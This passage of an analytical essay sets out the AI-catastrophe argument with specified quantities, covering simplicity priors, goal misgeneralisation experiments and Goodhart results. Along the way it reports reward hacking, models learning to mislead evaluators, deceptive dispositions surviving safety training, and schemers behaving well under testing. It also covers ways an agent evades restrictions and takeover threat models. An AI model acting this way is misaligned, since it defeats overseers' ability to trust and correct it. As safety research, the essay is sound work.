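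One reader answered that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse, perhaps very few would give it legs, but evolution often produces legs. Gyges compares the counting argument to the creationist claim that a working protein is too improbable to arise. The proteins for red and green vision are about 96 per cent alike, so evolution could reach one from the other in small steps. Both examples show that a selection process can reliably find rare things, but they don't show whether training reliably finds safe objectives.

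### Simplicity and volume

The most common candidate for μ is a *simplicity prior*, which gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. The best-known version, the Solomonoff prior, is defined by feeding random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program of n bits has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ because that is the probability that n random bits match it.

Cross and colleagues think a simplicity prior would be a natural way to estimate how likely catastrophic proxies are, since trained models seem to favour simple functions. But they concede that the choice of machine can make a given function's probability as large or as small as anyone likes. For example, on a machine where the one-bit program "0" stands for a particular catastrophic proxy, that proxy has a weight of at least one half. To make the estimate, they would need to know which machine, if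 any, corresponds to a real training process.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, mentions a standard reply that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, but this is little help with ambiguous objectives. Suppose one machine's prior makes the trainer's objective 1,000 times as probable as a proxy, and another's makes the proxy 1,000 times as probable as the trainer's objective. A million training examples that fit both objectives equally well leave both ratios unchanged. The ratios change only when the data include a case on which the objectives disagree.

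A measure taken from the networks themselves avoids the choice of machine. According to the *volume hypothesis*, training tends to find each kind of network in proportion to how much of the space of possible weights it fills. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) developed a way to estimate this volume. They move a trained network's weights in many random directions and record how far they can go before its behaviour changes noticeably, which they define as an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They then calculate the probability that randomly chosen initial weights would land in that region.

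The chance of randomly choosing weights that behave like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model, is about one in 10^360,000,000. Training found this network anyway, so the claim that friendly objectives are a vanishingly small fraction of the possibilities is, on its own, very little evidence that training will miss them. The relevant comparison is between that fraction and the fraction taken up by the alternatives. If safe models filled one part in 10^1,000 and catastrophic ones one part in 10^1,010, safe models would be ten billion times as common.

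Scherlis and Belrose made one such comparison, using image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. They "poisoned" one by training it to do badly on a set of held-out images while still doing well on its training images. By the end of training, the poisoned network filled a smaller volume than a normal one, as the hypothesis predicts, but its volume had been larger for much of the run. They call their results broadly consistent with the hypothesis and say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. The method also measures only the region around one network, while calculating μ(C) would require the total across all networks with a catastrophic objective.

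If training does favour simple functions, this partly weakens and partly strengthens the doom argument. Training should tend to avoid the thin spike in Cross and colleagues' proof, which looks like an unnecessary complication. (The spike might add little complexity, though, since "treat the worst state as the best" is a short instruction to add to a program that already represents human values.) On the other hand, human values are complicated, and a bias towards simplicity would favour any simpler objective that earned the same score.

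### What trained agents learned to pursue

Experiments with small agents mostly show errors of this second kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recalled that in the original experiment the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and that moving it in just a couple of per cent of training levels fixed the problem.

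Counting all the rules that fit the training levels, and weighting them equally, would not have predicted either result. Huge numbers of strange rules would have matched the original levels, but the agent learned a simple one. It then learned to collect the coin on the altered levels, although huge numbers of other rules would have matched those levels and failed elsewhere. The agent's original error also affected a large, easily described class of levels rather than a few isolated cases, so anyone who moved the coin would have found it at once.

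*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied the same kind of failure in three simple environments, two involving cheese and one involving keys and chests. In some levels, which the paper calls distinguishing, the intended goal and a proxy required different behaviour. The experimenters varied how often these levels appeared in training and compared several training methods. On the other levels, agents scored well with every method and almost every mix of levels, so those scores could not be used to tell which goal the agents had learned. On the distinguishing levels, results depended on the mix and the method. Agents that scored badly on the intended goal still tended to score well on the proxy, although the experimenters had never used the proxy as a training reward.

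*Minimax regret* training aims to reduce an agent's largest shortfall from the best achievable score on any level, whereas ordinary training aims to reduce its average shortfall. The largest shortfall is a sensible target because a strong optimiser is likely to exploit the worst error. However, the method covers only the levels that the training system can generate.

With language models, the scoring can cause the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it correct more often. Here training did instil what it rewarded. The scoring error was systematic, and more feedback from the same evaluators would probably have made it worse.

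*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that prompting a language model to show an unwanted trait during training can suppress that trait at test time. What a model learns from a set of examples therefore depends partly on the prompts that come with them, and counting the objectives that fit the examples would miss this.

Some evidence suggests that a bad disposition, once present, could survive further training. Hubinger pointed to experiments in which his team trained language models to misbehave in certain circumstances and to reason deceptively. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic replied that an implanted behaviour may respond to training differently from one that develops by itself. The experiments also can't show how often such a disposition would develop, because the team implanted it.

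Nobody tested whether these agents had an objective that would be catastrophic if a superintelligence pursued it. Developers could estimate how likely a particular training method is to produce such an objective by repeating the training. If they trained 100 models from different random starting weights and found no catastrophic objective, they could be 95 per cent confident that the probability was below about 3 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it was below one in a million would take about three million runs without a catastrophic objective. Developers would also need a test that recognised such an objective, and a schemer would behave well whenever it could tell that someone was testing it.

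## The argument with its quantities specified

Informal versions of the doom argument leave most of their quantities unstated. A full version needs eight:

- The *state space* X is the set of possible states of the world at some date T, with a rule for when two states count as different.
- The *boundary* fixes what belongs to the system S, such as particular computers, copies of a model or people who follow its instructions.
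- The *objective* g gives the value of each state to S. The function f gives its value to people, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.
- The *baseline distribution* p gives the probability of each state if nobody runs S.
- The *optimising power* k measures how strongly S concentrates probability on states it values. K is the most power that S could attain.
- The *error distribution* describes how large the difference between g and f is, and in which states.
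- The *disturbances* D are the things that might interrupt S, including everything people could do to stop it.
- The *catastrophe level* η is the human value at or below which an outcome counts as a catastrophe.

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* sets a time limit on its conclusion, which makes the conclusion checkable. Bensinger expects humanity to destroy itself within five years of the invention of STEM-level AGI, which he dates to the moment a developer correctly recognises that it could build such a system within a year.

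Where the boundary of S is drawn affects whether the system counts as controlled. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could build a helper from its own parts, or persuade a person outside to act for it. S has obeyed if it is only the robot, but has escaped if it includes the helper and the person. However, if S includes everyone who follows an AI's advice, it is also credited with things those people would have achieved anyway.

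The choice of η matters because the conclusion will be about an average. If expected human value is 0.01 or less, the chance of an outcome worth 0.1 or more is at most 10 per cent, since a higher chance would push the average above 0.01. But an expected value of 0.5 is compatible with an equal chance of the best world and the worst.

### Five premises and a breakpoint

The *breakpoint* k\* is the power above which expected human value stays at or below η. For the agent at the four-state railway junction, k\* is about 10 if η is 0.25 and about 45 if η is 0.01. If that agent's power could never exceed 20, it would be catastrophic at the 0.25 level but not at the 0.01 level.

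The argument then has five premises:

1. Training: an automatic procedure finds weights that score well on the trainer's objective.
2. Goal: the resulting system S acts to raise the expected value of an objective g over X, and keeps g from task to task.
3. Error: g differs from f in a way that gives it a breakpoint k\* for the chosen η.
4. Power: S can attain more power than k\*, so K > k\*.
5. Resistance: S rises above k\* and stays there until T, whatever people do from the list D.

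The conclusion is that if someone builds and runs S, expected human value at T will be η or less. This follows from the goal, error, power and resistance premises by the definition of the breakpoint, as long as g, k, p and X mean the same thing in each premise. Anyone who accepts that g has a breakpoint still has to compare K with k\*, and nobody has measured either for a real AI system.

The deduction doesn't use the training premise. That premise is meant to support the goal and error premises, and the meaning of "optimise" begins to change in this supporting step.

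### The bridging premises

Training optimises weights, while the goal premise concerns states of the world. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that weights which score well belong to a system that steers the world towards particular states. Bensinger claims that scientific work demands strategic thinking, and he also points to evolution. It selected brains for local problems such as avoiding poisonous berries and winning over powerful allies, and it produced minds that pursue goals and do science. Evolution is one example of the connection, but a network that recognises faces is a counterexample.

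Researchers test the goal premise by scoring behaviour in situations they set up, against an objective defined over a few variables. The error premise, however, is about g over all of X. So the argument also assumes that an objective that predicts S's behaviour in tests will predict it in untested situations, including those S creates.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) simulated selecting a recommendation algorithm by its estimated effect on a user's satisfaction. The estimate understated how far past recommendations would shift what the user asked for. Estimated and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across the candidate algorithms. Yet of 100,000 candidates, the one with the highest estimate had an actual score of 986, while the best available scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple example isn't compelling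 evidence about what happens in practice.

The argument also switches quantities when it moves from capability to power. Developers measure how well a system does at tasks, or how many nats of selection they have applied to its answers. The power premise is about k, which describes how far S can shift the probabilities of world states. A system that searches very well through a faulty model of the world, like the navigation device whose map included a collapsed bridge, may be able to shift them only a little. The argument therefore assumes that skill at tasks converts into power over outcomes.

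The last change comes in the resistance premise, where "power" shifts from meaning the ability to achieve goals to meaning power over people. The power-seeking theorems concern only the ability to achieve goals, so the argument also has to assume that S serves g best by disempowering people.

With the bridging premises in place, the argument has nine claims:

| Premise | Definition used | Status | Observation that would change it |
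|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the weights score well on the trainer's objective | Parameter fitting | Measured | Training runs that stop improving scores |
| Bridge: weights that score well belong to a system that steers | Parameter fitting, then steering | Assumed | Very capable systems whose choices no lasting objective helps to predict |
| Goal: S pursues g from task to task | Goal-directedness, scored against a stated g | Measured within tasks for goals that users supply; unknown for lasting goals | An objective that no user supplied, stated in advance, that predicts choices across unrelated tasks |
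| Bridge: g also predicts S in untested situations | Goal-directedness, then an objective over all of X | Assumed | New situations in which g and rival objectives favour different choices |
| Error: g has a breakpoint for η | Catastrophic proxy at level η | Existence proved under assumptions; frequency unknown | Many repeated training runs, with tests aimed at the worst states |
| Bridge: skill at tasks becomes power over outcomes | Task scores, then k | Assumed | Simulated worlds in which more skilful systems do, or don't, shift outcomes further |
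| Power: K exceeds k\* | k, on the same scale of g throughout | Unknown | A curve of human value against power that extends as far as K |
| Bridge: S serves g best by disempowering people | Ability to achieve goals, then control over people | Assumed; usefulness of power proved under assumptions | Systems that could take over a simulated world and choose to bargain |
| Resistance: S rises above k\* and stays there despite D | Robustness to a stated list | Unknown | One available action that reliably stops S |

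Tests aimed at the worst states would only partly help with the error premise. Cross and colleagues point out that if people regard a single state as the worst and researchers always test that state, no proxy that passes can be totally catastrophic. But a proxy that passes could still lead to a state worth barely more than zero.

### An illustration with 1,000 states

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of anything real. Suppose there are 1,000 possible states, and the values people assign to them are spread evenly from 0 to 1 (0.0005, 0.0015 and so on up to 0.9995). An agent assigns the same values as people to 990 of the states and random numbers to the other ten, which are selected at random. The agent then brings about whichever state it values most.

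If the ten new values fall between 0 and 1, a misvalued state usually has to score above 0.9995 to rank first. Each has about a 0.05 per cent chance of doing so, so the chance that one of the ten does is about 0.5 per cent. The expected human value of the result is 0.997.

If the new values fall between 0 and 2, each misvalued state has about an even chance of scoring higher than every correctly valued one. With ten misvalued states, one of them therefore scores highest about 99.9 per cent of the time. Because the errors fell on random states, that state's expected value to people is 0.5, the same as an average state's.

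Both agents disagree with people on 1 per cent of the states, and both score about 10 bits for bringing about a single favourite state, so the result depends on the range of their errors.

Now suppose the agent is a Boltzmann optimiser with limited power. All states are equally likely in the baseline, and the ten new values are evenly spaced across their range:

| Optimising power k | Human value, errors between 0 and 1 | Human value, errors between 0 and 2 |
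|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The two agents look much alike at k = 4 but not at k = 10.

Even the agent with the larger errors rarely produces the near-total loss that the doom argument predicts. Its favourite state is worth less than 0.01 to people about 1 per cent of the time. If the misvalued states are instead the ten that people consider worst, its favourite state is worth less than 0.01 in 99.9 per cent of cases.

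The result also changes if good states are rare. Suppose 990 of the states are worthless and the other ten have values from 0.05 to 0.95. If ten random states again get new values between 0 and 1, a misvalued state ranks highest about 40 per cent of the time, and that state is nearly always worthless. People who think human value is fragile presumably believe the real world is more like this example.

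The number of states matters too. With a million evenly spread states and the same 1 per cent rate of error, new values between 0 and 1.001 are enough for a misvalued state to have the highest value more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A large state space therefore makes even slight overvaluation dangerous if some of the overvalued states are bad.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove related results for errors that affect every option. Suppose human value is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, so the agent's valuations correlate with human ones at 0.9994. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, stricter selection raises expected human value to 0.99, where it stays. If they follow a power law, in which extreme errors are much more common, expected value first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the average without selection.

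For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest as a rough rule that selecting more strictly than the top 14 per cent may do harm when the correlation is 0.99, and that selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Selecting the top 1 per cent is only 6.6 bits of optimisation, far less than anyone would expect of a superintelligence.

Where the errors occur also matters in their theorems. They construct a case where the errors have the same average and variance at every level of human value, but the most extreme errors are most common in the worst states. Stricter selection then lowers expected human value without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops the same approach without assuming that errors are independent of true value.

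*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives the example of an AI with small errors, which might value people drinking green tea slightly too highly. Thorstad argues that the doom argument needs a much worse error, such as "rapid swamping", in which a system values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the disempowerment of humanity. In the illustration, rapid swamping would be a bad state that the agent values at 2.

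Thorstad doubts that capable language models have errors of this kind. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against one large error, but the models that METR found reward hacking also disavowed cheating when asked.

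### Earlier statements of the whole argument

Kovarik and colleagues come close to stating the argument formally. Their hypothesis, which they call "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", is that humanity would die out if an agent took almost any goal that people might specify to its extreme. Their argument for it has four premises: that attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, that an imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its environment, that enough disruption kills everyone, and that restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful agent. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

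Kovarik and colleagues call this the weak version because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. In the terms used here, the claim is that nearly every g has a breakpoint when η is set at extinction. A quantitative version would include an estimate of k\*. They leave K aside by assuming an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation.

They also ask what a state space must contain before a model can help anyone to evaluate the argument. Four of their conditions come from its premises:

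- Human concepts such as "happy" or "harm" can't be basic ingredients, so a model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" is uninformative.
- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The agent must have some way round restrictions, such as other agents to influence, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that exist as physical parts of the world, or mechanisms its designer didn't know about.

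The 1,000-state illustration fails at least three of these. Human value is one of its basic ingredients, it contains nothing to dismantle, and nobody tries to restrict the agent. It can show that the range of errors matters, but not what range to expect.

Cross and colleagues specify the state space, both value functions, the baseline, optimising power and the catastrophe level. Their model has no boundary between the agent and the world, and it includes nobody who resists the agent. They leave open how likely training is to produce each kind of error.

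The argument of Maier and colleagues is more detailed about where errors come from. They write the shortfall of a trained model f̂ from the best possible model f\* as

L(f̂) − L(f\*) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error,

where L is the loss on the full range of real situations. The three terms correspond to the limits on search, data and model size that keep training from meeting its objective exactly.

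That shows only that errors exist. The error premise requires more, since the agent with errors between 0 and 1 did almost perfectly. The errors that Maier and colleagues discuss are also in the scores given to models, not in the values given to world states. Their argument for loss of control needs a further step from fitting to steering. They suggest that deep learning's bias towards simple solutions, under optimisation pressure, leads to general mechanisms that support long-term planning, but they say that how agency emerges is only partly understood.

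Other statements of the argument use probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10 per cent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organises its evidence under claims closely related to his premises. The claim that some systems will pursue goals consistently over long periods resembles the goal premise, and the claim that power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity covers much of the resistance premise. These versions state a date and a kind of catastrophe, but their premises don't include a measure of power or a distribution of errors. Two people who assign different probabilities may therefore not know which measurement would bring their estimates closer.

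Three of Bensinger's premises use the phrase "strong default". He acknowledges that someone could accept all three and still deny that together they are strong enough to support his conclusion. He says he could reply by switching to a probabilistic argument, or by stipulating that "strong default" means strong enough for the conclusion. With that stipulation the conclusion follows, but the three premises become harder to establish.

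### What the specification does for the case

People who take the risk seriously can find support in a version like this one. Kovarik and colleagues think that a sceptic of AI risk could accept their weak version, because it doesn't claim that extreme optimisation is achievable. They also hope that researchers can split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. For instance, researchers could test the table's entry on whether goals persist across tasks before anyone knows how to measure K.

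Maier and colleagues consider the missing numbers themselves a reason to limit optimisation now. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't show that K exceeds k\*, which the claim that AI will very probably destroy humanity also requires.

Thorstad draws the opposite lesson. He and Gallow think the argument from power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about how AI systems learn and what motivates them, although many people have presented it as needing few assumptions about what these systems are like or what they want. The table largely supports him, since all four bridging premises are assumptions and three of them concern how a particular kind of system would behave. Thorstad adds that the level of political concern about existential risk calls for a correspondingly strong argument.

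A list of unproved premises can also make a conclusion look less likely than it is. Carlsmith warns that people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers their estimate for the conclusion. Someone who never goes above 95 per cent for a premise would reach at most 77 per cent with the five main premises and 63 per cent with all nine claims, even though the argument needs the bridges whether or not they are listed. He also warns that compressing an argument into a few premises can hide how many things have to be true.

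The conclusion could still be true if some premises are false, which is why Carlsmith treats estimates based on his own premises as lower bounds. Many systems, each below the breakpoint, might together do what none could do alone, or a system might cause a disaster without any objective that lasts from one task to the next.

Kovarik and colleagues suggest that some of the entries marked "unknown" may stay unknown. A model that met all their conditions might be too complicated for anyone to solve, and direct experiments might require building the dangerous system. Present scientific methods could then be unable to establish whether the risk of extinction from AI is real. They compare the problem to arguing about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A diagram in which the Moon stands still can't settle that argument for either side, and a simple model in which the AI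 turns out to be harmless can't settle the argument about extinction.

Readers can use the nine claims to check anyone's overall estimate. If each claim had the same probability given the ones before it, a 90 per cent chance that all nine hold would require a probability of almost 99 per cent for each, while a 10 per cent chance would require only about 77 per cent.
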